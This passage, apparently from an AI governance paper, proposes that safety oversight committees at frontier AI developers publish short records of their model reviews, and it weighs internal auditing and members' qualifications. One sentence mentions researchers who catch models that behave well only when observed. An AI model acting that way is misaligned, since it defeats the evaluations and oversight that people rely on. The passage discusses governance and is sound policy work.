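Another alternative is to disclose what a body reviewed and decided. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose something close to this for models that developers use internally, often to automate their own research. They want developers to disclose information about the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safety measures, and governance. Some of it could go into public documents and some into the private reports that the newer AI laws require.

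For a safety oversight body, a useful record could be very short. For every major model that a developer released or cancelled, it might publish:

- the date on which the body reviewed the model, if it did
- whether members received the full test reports or only a summary
- whether they asked for further tests or safeguards, and whether staff carried these out before the decision
- whether the body agreed with management.

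Four lines like these would have shown whether OpenAI's committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. They would also expose a token appointment, since after a few launches readers would notice an expert who never asked for anything. Publishing some of this has precedent. Axon's former ethics board issued two annual reports, according to Schuett and colleagues, and Google's short-lived council had planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

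Such records can also mislead. Members who expect the public to read about their disagreements may speak less frankly, or settle them before the meeting to keep them out of the record. A committee could request a trivial extra test before every launch to look diligent. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests one possible check. Internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board, could examine whether the company's risk management works, including whether the committee's requests made any difference. Schuett warns that senior management can capture these auditors and that their value depends on their ability to recognise bad practices. Outsiders would therefore have the same questions about the auditors as about the committee.

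A record of decisions is also hard to interpret without knowing who made them. Suppose two committees each approve a model at their first meeting and ask for no further tests. One includes a researcher who has spent years catching models that behave well only when observed, and the other consists of lawyers and investors. The first committee may have approved the model because the evidence was good, while the second may not have known what evidence was missing. If a legislature could require only one kind of disclosure, the record would be the better choice because it is more informative than the members' qualifications alone. But including those qualifications would add only about a page of text a year and make the record much easier to judge.
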